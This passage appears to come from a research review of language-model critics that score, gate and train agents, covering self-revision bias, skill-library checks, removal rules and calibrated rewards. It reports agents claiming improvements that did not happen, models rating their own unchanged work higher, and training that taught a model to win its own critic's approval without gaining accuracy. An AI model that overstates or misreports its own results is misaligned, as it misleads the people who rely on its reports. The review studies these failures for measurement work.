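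Darshan and Divekar identify two separate problems. First, when one model had to suggest edits for all four criteria together, its advice became vague. The advice's average specificity score, as rated by another language model, fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Second, combining the best instruction for each criterion from the separate runs into one prompt lowered the correlation to 0.220, below the 0.284 of the generic prompt.

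They suggest that long instructions drew attention away from short ones, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction had about four. Their results fit this explanation poorly. The correlation for relevance rose from 0.168 with separate prompts to 0.257 with the combined prompt, and most of the decline was in consistency, which fell from 0.363 to 0.105.

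The failure to improve mostly did not occur with stronger models. With DeepSeek v4, joint prompts covering all four criteria started at 0.38 to 0.39 and reached 0.41 to 0.43, while separate prompts rose from 0.287 to 0.403. Darshan and Divekar emphasise the larger gain from separate tuning, but the separate prompts started lower and finished slightly below the best joint prompt. A developer with a strong critic could therefore try a joint prompt first and compare it with separate prompts on labels not used to tune either.

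### Correcting or rewriting

The methods differ widely in how many labels they need and where those labels came from.

| Method | Labels used for fitting | Source of labels | Scores single outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRECISE | 30 or 100 queries | Humans | Corrects only the average |
| Causal Judge Evaluation | About 250 in the low-cost example | GPT-5 | Yes |
| RubricForge (τ-bench) | 85 for rewriting, 26 for selection | A program | Yes |
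| *Who Grades the Grader?* | 10, plus a hidden audit set | Reference items | Yes |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Existing labelled datasets | Human decisions and other ground truth | Yes |
| Darshan and Divekar | 160 summaries, each scored on four criteria | Human experts | Yes |

The risk of overfitting depends on how much the labels can change the critic. PPI estimates only one average error and perhaps a weight. A rising curve fitted to the critic's scores can change them in more ways, but it can't reverse their ranking. A rewritten rubric can contain almost any rule, including rules that happen to fit a few labelled cases, so it needs separate labels for selection and for a final test, which is difficult when labels are scarce.

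Rewriting is rarely the best use of labels when the goal is to estimate a single average. Suppose a developer has 100 labels and the critic from the theory's worked example, whose correlation with human scores is 0.63. With plentiful critic scores, using all the labels for correction gives the same precision as 100/(1 − 0.40), or about 167, labels would give alone. If the developer uses 50 labels for rewriting, the other 50 match that precision only if the correlation rises to 0.84. The largest gain in correlation that Darshan and Divekar found, from 0.287 to 0.403, would raise the effective number of labels from only 1.09 to 1.19 times the actual number, if their rank correlations are treated as ordinary correlations.

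Rewriting the critic looks better over a long optimisation run, because each new version of the agent needs fresh labels for its correction but can share the same rewritten critic. With 50 labels for each of ten versions, using 50 more for rewriting adds 10% to the total. The rewrite saves about as many labels as it uses if the correlation rises from 0.63 to about 0.67 and stays there as the agent changes. Correcting the average doesn't help with choosing between individual drafts or trajectories, so even a rewrite that needs many labels may be worthwhile for that purpose if fresh labels show that the critic now ranks outputs for the same task better.

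## Experiments in which the critic decides what the agent keeps

When a critic decides which draft, skill or change an agent keeps, each of its errors alters what the agent works from next, and errors can build up over many rounds. This doesn't happen when a critic only scores stored outputs, because the scores don't change them.

### Repeated revision

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop in which one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. The loop keeps a revision only if the model scores it above the previous version. The paper defined self-bias as the mean difference between the model's score and the true score. A few large overestimates can cancel out many small underestimates in that mean, so the paper also measured skewness, which is 0 when the errors are symmetric and rises towards 1 as they become one-sided.

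To check the result against human judgment, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations for each model, before revision and after ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error lowered the score by 1 point and each major error by 5, down to a minimum of −25.

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
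| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The human scores did not measurably improve, so the bias grew because the models rated their own work more highly. In one example, the Yoruba sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's translation reversed the meaning, and both GPT-4 and the human scored it −11. After two revisions, the meaning was still reversed and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

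The acceptance rule would produce some of this growth even in a model with no preference for its own text. If all eleven versions of a translation are equally good, and the critic's errors vary independently between them with standard deviation σ, keeping the highest-scoring version raises the expected score by 1.59σ. This is the winner's curse again. A σ of about 4 points, less than the deduction for one major error, would be enough to produce GPT-4's whole increase. The growth in measured bias is therefore not evidence that self-preference gets stronger.

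Bias can also grow while the work improves. Asked to write a text containing about 30 given words, GPT-3.5 included all of them about 2% of the time at first and about 20% by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster. Xu and colleagues report that larger models and accurate external feedback reduced the bias and led to real improvement.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern in newer models when the loop changed the model's weights. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the critic's reward caused the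 inflated acceptance rate.

Critics from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The AUC in the table is calculated from each critic's two pass rates.

| Critic | Wrong answers passed, before → after training | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-critique) | 65% → 91% | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.69 → 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.64 → 0.54 |
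| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| Pass only if all three families agree | 44% → 55% | 0.66 → 0.54 |

Telling the critic to recompute the answer before judging did not help much, and it still passed 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the agent's, it passed only 1.2%. The re-solving model describes how a critic works when it commits first, but a critic that only reads the agent's answer seems to judge how plausible it looks.

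The size of this improvement depends on an unusual set-up. Zhou kept the agent's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning, but as a critic the same model could solve about 93% of the questions the agent missed. A critic has no such advantage over an agent that already uses its full reasoning ability. Such an agent also makes fewer errors to exploit, and when the agent could reason, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

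Revision can also lose information when no critic is involved. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote skills for 30 rounds without feedback. It was more likely to drop items that were missing from its own skills for the same tasks than other items. The dropped items are probably the most valuable part of a skill, since the model can't supply them unaided.

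### A critic as the gate for skill changes

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the re-solving model, ran a small trial in which a critic acted as the gate, deciding which changes to accept. They compared it with a verifier (a program that checks correctness mechanically) that used the answer key, and with a gate that accepted changes at random. They had first screened critics on stored outputs, and a critic passed if its within-question AUC was clearly above 0.5. They ran each gate three times on factual questions and twice on research mathematics.

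| Task | Gate | AUC | Final accuracy | Harmful changes accepted | Good changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Verifier | – | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | Critic that passed the screen | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | Critic that failed the screen | 0.620 | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual questions | Random | – | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | – | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
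| Mathematics | Critic that failed the screen | 0.425 | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

On mathematics, both runs with the critic ended below both runs with the random gate. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a critic that fails the screen can be harmful. But with only two runs per gate, chance alone would separate two equally good gates this cleanly, in one direction or the other, one time in three.

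The random gate also seems to have been lucky. A gate that ignores quality accepts harmful and good changes at the same rate, so the share of harmful changes it accepts and the share of good changes it rejects should add up to about 100%. On mathematics, these two error rates add up to 50% for the random gate and 100% for the critic. The critic's decisions were therefore no better than a coin flip, but not clearly worse.

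On factual questions, the critic that passed the screen accepted no harmful changes, but the agent's average accuracy was lower with it than with any of the other three gates. The critic also rejected 44% of the good changes, which is a serious loss when an optimiser proposes only a few. Its range of results across runs overlapped with the random gate's, so their order may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the screen predicts which errors a gate makes, but not how well the agent performs in the end.

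Even the conclusion about errors needs more data. A rate of 44% matches four out of nine, which suggests that each rate is based on very few decisions. If the critic had rejected nine out of nine harmful changes, its true false-pass rate could still be as high as 28%.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study called GAUGE found that critic gates on a customer-service benchmark promoted the worse agent when two agents were close in quality. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a critic that read only the skills' text ranked 108 of 126 pairs of finished skills in the same order as executable tests. The pairs reuse the same skills, so they are not independent, and finished skills probably differ more than successive edits of one skill. The same study scored proposed edits by the predicted chance of a repair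 minus twice the predicted chance of a regression, which gives more weight to avoiding harm than to gaining improvements.

### Long loops and evidence from outside

A critic may fail because the evidence it needs is not in the text it reads. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a web app's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated the sign-ups from features such as page size, the number of steps and whether there was a clear button. Neither the agent nor the critics could see the simulator's formula.

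The experiment compared three gates, or rules for choosing which of the agent's edits to keep. Under the first, an edit was kept if the agent claimed it was an improvement. The second used a stronger model as a critic, which read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Under the third, an edit was kept only if the simulator's count of sign-ups rose. Each gate had three runs of six rounds, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

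| Gate | Harmful edits accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger critic | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its edits failed to raise sign-ups. In one run that relied on these claims, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds, then fell to 91 after the agent added a testimonial and other plausible features. The loop's log still showed six improvements. Every unproductive edit that the two text-based gates accepted on this task reduced sign-ups, so the main problem was decline.

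The critic's rates correspond to accepting 4 of 10 harmful edits and 5 of 8 improvements, for an AUC of 0.61. A critic that accepted nine of the 18 edits at random would do at least this well about a third of the time, so the actual critic may have been no better than chance.

Park and Choi then gave the critic a task with five requirements that it could check in the files, such as an email field and a page of 40 to 80 words. The critic made no errors on this task, while the gate based on the agent's claims still accepted many useless edits. This is good evidence that the critic had trouble with the original task because it lacked information. The information mattered mainly for deciding which edits to keep. When the agent learned only whether the simulator gate had accepted an edit, and not the sign-up count, the final average was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also saw the count.

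The simulator gate was bound to do well, because the same simulator measured the result. The gate also accepted an edit that removed email verification. The critic had rejected that edit, saying it would only inflate unverified sign-ups, and a real business might well agree with the critic. Outside evidence can replace a critic's bias with the bias of a narrow metric.

### Checks before a skill enters the library

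Errors can spread further in a skill library, because an agent writes new skills with the old ones in view. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tested whether checks on new skills could prevent this. A skill first had to pass three checks:

- Its format had to be valid.
- The agent had to do at least as well with the skill as without it on 14 held-out tasks.
- A language-model critic had to find no invented facts, unsafe advice or contradictions with existing skills.

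A final step added skills one at a time and kept each one only if it improved the whole set's performance on the held-out tasks. The main test used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents work in a command line and a program checks the result.

| Round | Success without checks (skills in use) | Success with checks (skills in use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% (35) | 52% (5) |
| 2 | 60% (68) | 58% (15) |
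| 3 | 62% (105) | 62% (25) |
| 4 | 52% (141) | 68% (30) |
| 5 | 50% (179) | 72% (37) |

The critic was one of the less important checks. Removing it lowered final success from 72% to 68%, while removing the held-out replay lowered it to 62% and removing the selection of the whole set lowered it to 64%. The replay probably uses the most compute of the three initial checks because it runs the agent, which is itself a language model, although the paper describes the replay as needing no language-model calls.

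Without checks, performance fell by 12.3 points after round 3. Deleting the eight harmful skills that the researchers identified recovered only 1.7 points, and deleting those and every skill written under their influence recovered 6.7. A developer who had saved the library from round 3 could undo the damage by restoring it, although Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible. It is harder to remove the damage while keeping the good skills that came later.

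The size of the benefit is uncertain. The agent was tested on the same 50 tasks it had learned its skills from, and the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide. On 200 shell tasks from another benchmark, the library with checks scored 69.0% and the one without scored 65.5%, a difference of seven tasks that could easily be due to chance. The replay has only 14 tasks, so each one changes the score by about 7 points. This makes the check noisy, and it can admit harmful skills or reject useful ones.

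### Removing skills that fail

Libraries also need a rule for removing bad skills that get past the checks. *Library Drift* (2026), by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, removes a skill if it has failed in at least 55% of its uses, once the agent has used it at least 100 times. The agent's success rate on hard programming tasks rose by 33 points over 100 rounds with this rule, a limit of 50 skills and a guide for writing new ones.

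A stricter version removed skills after only 20 uses if they failed at least as often as they succeeded. It left two skills in the library, and success fell by about 2 points. Programs judged success in that study, so the drop came from removing skills on too little evidence, not from a biased critic.

The same team then studied biased critics in *The Blind Curator* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They added errors to a reward that was otherwise always correct, so any change in behaviour came from those errors. Removal kept working when false passes and false fails were equally common, but when the errors were failures marked as passes, it stopped beyond a sharp threshold. Collecting more data did not restart it.

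A simple illustration shows why. Suppose a skill fails 60% of the time, and the library removes any skill with an observed failure rate above 30%. If the critic makes no false fails and passes a share f of the failures, the observed failure rate is

0.60 × (1 − f),

which is below 30% whenever f is more than 50%. With f = 60%, the observed rate settles at 24%. Bad luck could still remove the skill early on, with a probability of about 20% after 10 uses and 7% after 100. After 1,000 uses the chance is practically zero, so more data makes the mistake more certain.

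If the critic reverses a share e of all its verdicts, in both directions, the observed failure rate is 0.60 × (1 − e) + 0.40 × e = 0.60 − 0.20e. This rate stays above 50% as long as the critic is right more often than wrong, so enough uses will still show that the skill is bad. However, once e exceeds 25%, the 30% rule would also remove a good skill that fails only 10% of the time.

The rule in *Library Drift* protects good skills from symmetric noise, because random errors can't push a skill that usually succeeds above a 55% failure rate. But it tolerates far fewer false passes. The table shows the false-pass rate above which each rule never removes a skill in the long run, assuming no false fails.

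| True failure rate of the skill | Rule: remove above 30% observed failures | Rule: remove at 55% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

When the grader passes more than 45% of failures, the *Library Drift* rule can't remove even a skill that always fails. This fits *The Blind Curator*, which found the problem in every domain and at every failure rate tested, except with graders that had almost no false passes.

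Real critics can easily exceed these limits. The outside critics in the robot test passed 27% to 31% of failures. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a critic helping to manage a library of spatial-reasoning skills accepted 9% of the skill uses it should have rejected, which is low for a critic but still above the 8% limit in the table. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a library with a stricter rule, which removes a skill when its success rate falls below 5%. If a critic with a false-pass rate just above 5% judged those successes, the library would permanently keep a skill that never worked.

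### Planting known defects

*The Blind Curator* proposes an audit that developers can run before deployment. They plant known defects in outputs, so they know the correct verdict without human labels. The share of these defective outputs that the critic passes estimates its false-pass rate, which developers can compare with the threshold for the removal rule.

The number of defects needed to test a critic depends on the rule's threshold for the false-pass rate. If the threshold is 50%, a critic that catches all of five independent defects is probably below it, since a critic with a 50% false-pass rate would catch all five only 3% of the time. If the threshold is 8%, the critic would have to catch all of about 35 defects for similar confidence.

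Failing the audit is more informative than passing it, since a critic that misses obvious defects will probably also miss subtle ones. Passing is weaker evidence because planted defects may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, especially in self-critique. Developers can reduce this problem by including real failures that humans have labelled and by planting defects that resemble them.

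### Removing skills the model no longer needs

A library may also drop a skill because a newer model can manage without it. Many published rules drop a skill when its gain (the score with the skill minus the score without it) is close to zero. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, point out that the gain is also close to zero when the model fails both with and without the skill. Running the same task more times can't distinguish the two cases, because the gain really is zero in both.

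Wang and colleagues tested this on a library of skills, with tasks generated from each skill. A published rule removes any skill that changes the score by less than 0.10 in either direction. It removed 57.5% of the skills where the model failed both with and without them. Wang and colleagues propose removing a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it. When they used one set of tasks to choose the skills and another to check the decisions, their rule still wrongly removed 14% of the skills where the model failed both ways, compared with 45% for the published rule.

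Under this rule, false passes raise the model's score without the skill and can lead to the removal of a skill the model needs, whereas they help keep bad skills when the library counts failures. If the model succeeds 60% of the time without the skill, and the critic passes every success and half the failures, the observed score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, just enough for removal. In the study, Qwen3.6-27B was both the critic and the main agent, so it could have passed its own mistakes.

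A critic that can't reliably tell good outputs from bad ones also distorts the gain rule. Suppose its true-pass rate (how often it passes good outputs) and its false-pass rate (how often it passes bad ones) are the same with and without the skill. The observed gain is then the true gain multiplied by J, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. If J is 0.4, a true gain of 0.20 is measured as 0.08, and the rule removes a useful skill.

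### Error direction and average scores

The more damaging error depends on the decision, so a critic that is acceptable for one decision may be unsuitable for another.

| Decision | Effect of a false pass | Effect of a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a change to the agent | Can let in a harmful change that later changes build on | Can discard an improvement |
| Remove a skill that fails often | Protects a bad skill | Can remove a good skill |
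| Remove a skill the model can do without | Can remove a skill the model needs | Keeps an unnecessary skill |
| Write a new skill after repeated failures | Hides the need for a new skill | Can lead to an unnecessary skill |

False passes seem to be the more common problem for agents' critics. *OSReward* (2026) tested critics of agents that operate computers and found that two thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks accepted as complete. This was every critic's most common mistake. The critics relied far more on the agent's account than on screenshots, so they could miss a failed run when the agent confidently claimed success. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes similar leniency in production.

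An average score can hide this. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, and the critic passes 90% of the successes and 40% of the failures. The critic's average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, which matches the agent's true success rate. But with this critic, the rule in *Library Drift* would protect every skill that fails less than 90% of the time. Correcting the average with human labels would change nothing, because the average is already unbiased.

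A bad skill may barely change the agent's overall success rate, even if that rate is measured accurately. If the agent uses the skill on 2% of tasks and it lowers success on those tasks by 20 points, the overall rate falls by only 0.4 points. Detecting a drop that small with independent samples would take well over 100,000 tasks per version of the agent.

*The Blind Curator* found this kind of hidden failure in its experiments. The quality of the agent's work fell only where the false passes also prevented new skills from being written, and otherwise held steady. The total number of removals can also look normal, because a full library still drops skills to make room for new ones. The researchers therefore counted those removals separately from removals for poor performance. Developers can do the same to check whether their own removal rule still works.

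Improving a critic's average accuracy can make it worse at catching failures. *JET* (2026) improves agents with the help of an evolving critic. Evolution cut the critic's average error on validation data from 0.164 to 0.098. On new tasks, the evolved critic was more accurate overall than one with a fixed rubric because it scored partly successful work better. But the fixed-rubric critic was better at recognising the few complete failures, which are the most important cases for a removal rule to detect.

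## Experiments that train or steer agents with calibrated scores

Several AI developers let a model judge its own answers during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier can supply the reward in mathematics or programming, but tasks such as creative writing need a critic.

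### Self-critique in the training of large models

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as its own critic on such tasks. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which K2 writes several responses, then ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics, some of which human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The developers first used preference data to train K2 as a judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the critic with K2's latest answers to tasks that a verifier can check.

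These updates address a weakness of fixed critics, which can miss more errors as the agent improves. A critic that keeps training on the agent's newest mistakes is more likely to keep up, at least in mathematics and programming. Bai and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to subjective tasks, but their evidence is the finished model's performance, which also depends on the rest of the training, so the critic's contribution is unclear.

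They also acknowledge that their rubrics may favour confident answers, because the rules penalise hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. Checkable tasks probably won't correct this bias, since a verifier passes a correct answer whether or not it is hedged.

Moonshot's next model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026), uses a more elaborate critic. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes this critic as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of two-way comparisons. Tournaments help when a critic gives the same score to many answers to one prompt. For this reason, two other methods, Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL, also turn repeated comparisons into rewards (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). However, a tournament ranks one answer first even if every answer is bad.

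DeepSeek-V4, another Chinese open model, also scores its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify. According to the technical notes in *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the developers train the model's writing and judging together. Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms* says this replaces the usual reward model, a separate network that outputs a single number.

*StraTA* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, adding the agent's judgments of its own steps, with only a small weight, to a reward for the final outcome. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of these judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, measured against GPT-5.5's verdicts. Judging probably also became easier, since the paper's accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms) imply that the share of the agent's steps that were flawed fell from at least 46% to at most 38%.

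Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the developers of K2, K3 and DeepSeek-V4 don't report whether their critics' scores are calibrated. In their own experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor use a critic whose scores are meant to be probabilities.

### From a verdict to a probability

The critic is a Qwen model with about 27 billion parameters and an extra output layer trained to choose between named options. It reads a problem and an answer, without the answer key, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It writes no reasoning, so each question takes a single pass through the model.

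To reduce position effects, Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the critic each question twice, once with "correct" listed first and once with it listed second, and average the two probabilities. If the critic gives 0.85 in one order and 0.75 in the other, the averaged score p is 0.80.

They then apply a Platt fit, which adjusts the score with two parameters:

r = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. The parameter a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and b shifts them all up or down. The researchers fitted a and b on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, written by four other models and labelled with an answer key, and kept both parameters fixed during training.

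For comparison, they built an ordinary critic from the same Qwen model. It gets the same prompt, but its score is the model's probability that the next token is the letter of the "correct" option. They averaged its scores in the same way and calibrated them with a separate Platt fit on the same labels. The fits change the two critics' scores as follows.

| Averaged score p | Decision critic (a = 1.036, b = −0.556) | Ordinary critic (a = 0.718, b = −0.799) |
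|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Two measures are used to evaluate the resulting probabilities. The expected calibration error is calculated by sorting outputs into bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct outputs, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin. The Brier score is the average of (r − y)², where r is the output's score and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

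A critic can have zero calibration error and still be unable to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. If 60 of 100 outputs are correct and a critic gives every output 0.6, its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second critic gives 0.90 to 60 outputs, of which 54 are correct, and 0.15 to the other 40, of which 6 are correct. Its calibration error is also 0, but its Brier score is about 0.11.

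The training method is a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The agent writes eight answers to each problem, and each answer is weighted by its reward minus the group's average. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other seven score 0.1, the average is 0.2, so training pushes towards the first answer with a weight of 0.7 and away from each of the others with a weight of 0.1. Standard GRPO also divides these weights by the group's standard deviation, so stretching all the scores by the same factor would have no effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor omit this step, so larger differences in score produce larger updates.

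### Results on mathematics

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained an agent, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on competition mathematics, with 32 problems per step, and changed only the reward between runs. They included a run with random rewards to check whether training alone caused the gains, which can happen with Qwen models. All tests were scored against answer keys.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gain over the untrained model |
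|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | +0.65 points |
| Ordinary critic | 75.5% | +3.35 points |
| Decision critic | 76.8% | +4.65 points |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 points |

Training with the decision critic's rewards beat training with random rewards by 4.0 points (95% interval 2.05 to 6.05). It came within 0.1 points of training with the answer key, though the interval allows for a shortfall of up to 1.75 points. This is good evidence that a critic without access to the answer key can train a model on problems of this kind.

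The 1.3-point difference between the two critics was not significant (interval −0.5 to +3.1). Halfway through training, the ordinary critic led by 74.8% to 73.9%. Each reward was used in only one training run, and testing the same saved model twice gave results about a point apart.

The critics were also much stronger than the agent, with roughly 15 times as many parameters. Under the re-solving model, a critic that can solve most of the problems itself should grade them well. The result therefore supports using a strong critic to train a weak agent, but it doesn't show that a model can train itself this way.

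The logs contain no sign that the agent learned to exploit the decision critic. The critic's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the agent's true accuracy throughout the run, whereas Zhou's self-critic accepted more and more wrong answers during training. However, the run lasted only 100 steps and covered 3,200 problems, fewer than the 5,584 in the training set, so the agent had little opportunity to find the critic's weaknesses.

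### What calibration contributes

A Platt fit with a positive slope a never changes the order of two scores, so the decision critic's better ranking must come from the model itself. On the agent's own answers during training, its AUC was 0.956, against 0.943 for the ordinary critic. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, against 52.3% for the ordinary critic. The extra output layer alone doesn't explain this advantage. When the researchers trained a new output layer on the original Qwen model, its Brier scores on stored outputs were still clearly worse than the decision critic's on three of four benchmarks. The decision critic's training therefore probably also improved how the model represents answers internally.

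The experiment can't isolate the effect of calibration on training, because both critics had a Platt fit. A direct test would train one agent on the decision critic's raw scores and another on its calibrated scores. The difference might be small, because the slope *a* of that critic's fit is close to 1. If a good answer has a raw score of 0.9 and a bad one 0.3, the fit widens the gap only from 0.60 to 0.66. The ordinary critic's fit narrows the same gap to 0.49, which makes the updates to its agent smaller and may explain part of that agent's slightly lower result.

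Calibration can still matter in three ways. First, it can affect the size of updates, especially in groups where every answer is wrong. An answer key gives all eight answers zero, so there is no update, but a critic still gives the highest score to whichever wrong answer looks best. Well-calibrated scores would all be low and close together, so the resulting harmful update would be small. Such groups are common. In 57% of all groups, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong.

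The second is the use of thresholds. A rule that accepts answers scored above 0.8 has a clear meaning only if about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct.

The third is the comparison of averages across questions. Suppose version A of an agent gets raw scores of 0.99 and 0.30 on two questions, and version B gets 0.65 on both. B has the higher average, 0.650 to 0.645. After the decision critic's fit, the averages are 0.59 for A and 0.52 for B, so a gate would choose A instead, even though the individual scores are still in the same order.

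A fit can also make scores worse on a new kind of task. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the fits from mathematics to four other areas, including science questions and programming. In all four, calibration error fell for the decision critic and rose for the ordinary critic. The decision critic was still overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs it had given a raw score above 0.9 were correct, probably because reading a program often doesn't reveal the rare input that breaks it. Refitting with 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

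About 100 labels were also enough for the decision critic to reach nearly its best Brier score on stored outputs. But the training runs used the fit from 1,024 labels, so it remains untested whether 100 labels are enough to train an agent.

### Labels from a different mix of problems

The decision critic's calibration failed when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the agent only on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The critic's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The calibration error was 0.11, as large as the gap between these averages, so almost all of the error came from scores that were too high.

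The mix of answers in the labelled set, 36% of which were correct, probably explains much of this. The critic's scores were slightly too low on the full training set, where the agent solved more than two thirds of the problems at least half the time, and too high on the hard problems. The fit assumed a rate of correct answers that was too low for the full training set and too high for the hard problems.

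If the critic scored correct answers the same way in both sets, and wrong answers likewise, the correction would be simple. One would multiply the odds implied by each score by

(0.17/0.83) / (0.36/0.64) ≈ 0.36.

A score of 0.50 would become 0.27, 0.20 would become 0.08, and 0.95 would become 0.87. The gap between the two doubtful answers would shrink from 0.30 to 0.18, while the clearly good answer would still score much higher. Training would then respond less to small differences between answers that are probably all wrong. The assumption is only approximately true, because a change in the mix alone would leave the critic's AUC unchanged, but it also fell, to 0.89.

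Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the critic on about 100 labelled hard answers. That should be enough to detect an error this large, since an accuracy of 17% measured on 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.04. But refitting can't make the critic better at recognising correct answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the critic accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so about four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. Lowering all the scores would make it accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

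On these problems, the critic also gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before the first error. If it assigned full probability to a first error at step seven of ten, the attempt earned half of 6/10, or 0.3. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. The researchers attribute this narrow margin to overconfidence, but most of the 0.41 comes from partial credit. Failed attempts had an average progress of 0.51, so even a critic that identified every wrong answer would have given them about 0.26.

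| Reward on hard problems (50 steps) | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Critic only | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 75.3% |
| Answer key, with the critic's partial credit for wrong answers | 75.7% |

The differences between the three trained models could be due to chance, but the critic did find real errors. The researchers had the agent restart 800 failed attempts from just before the step that the critic had flagged, and again from just after it. The agent reached the right answer in 13.3% of the restarts from before the step and 6.9% of those from after it. For steps chosen at random, the two rates were almost equal. Developers could run the same check without labelling any steps, wherever they can restore an earlier state and verify the final result.

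The calibration failure on hard problems shows that a Platt fit, like a correction of the average, needs new labels when the agent or its tasks change.

### Confidence before each step

A critic can also act while the agent is working, for example by flagging a risky action for review before the agent takes it. To do this, the critic must predict the action's effect from the current situation. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps the critic by keeping a record of its earlier predictions and what happened next.

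After each task, a language model reads the whole trajectory five times and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote. The bank stores each step with its label and the confidence the critic gave it in advance. When the agent proposes an action, the system shows the critic the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones. These examples can show where the critic was overconfident in similar situations. The same model serves as agent, critic and labeller, so the method is self-critique without human labels.

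Zeng and colleagues tested the method with three models on four benchmarks of web, phone and command-line tasks. It matched or beat six other training-free methods on calibration error, Brier score and AUC in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the bank reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error from 0.318 to 0.176. The model's AUC rose only from 0.672 to 0.704, so the bank corrected the level of the scores more than their ranking.

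The probabilities were still poor. Only 19.4% of GPT-5.4's steps on Mind2Web were correct, so a critic that always answered 0.194 would have had a Brier score of 0.156, better than the bank's 0.206. The published shares of correct steps imply that the bank beats such a constant in only one of the twelve combinations. A constant can't help choose which steps to review, but the comparison suggests that a Platt fit on a small labelled sample would improve the bank's scores considerably.

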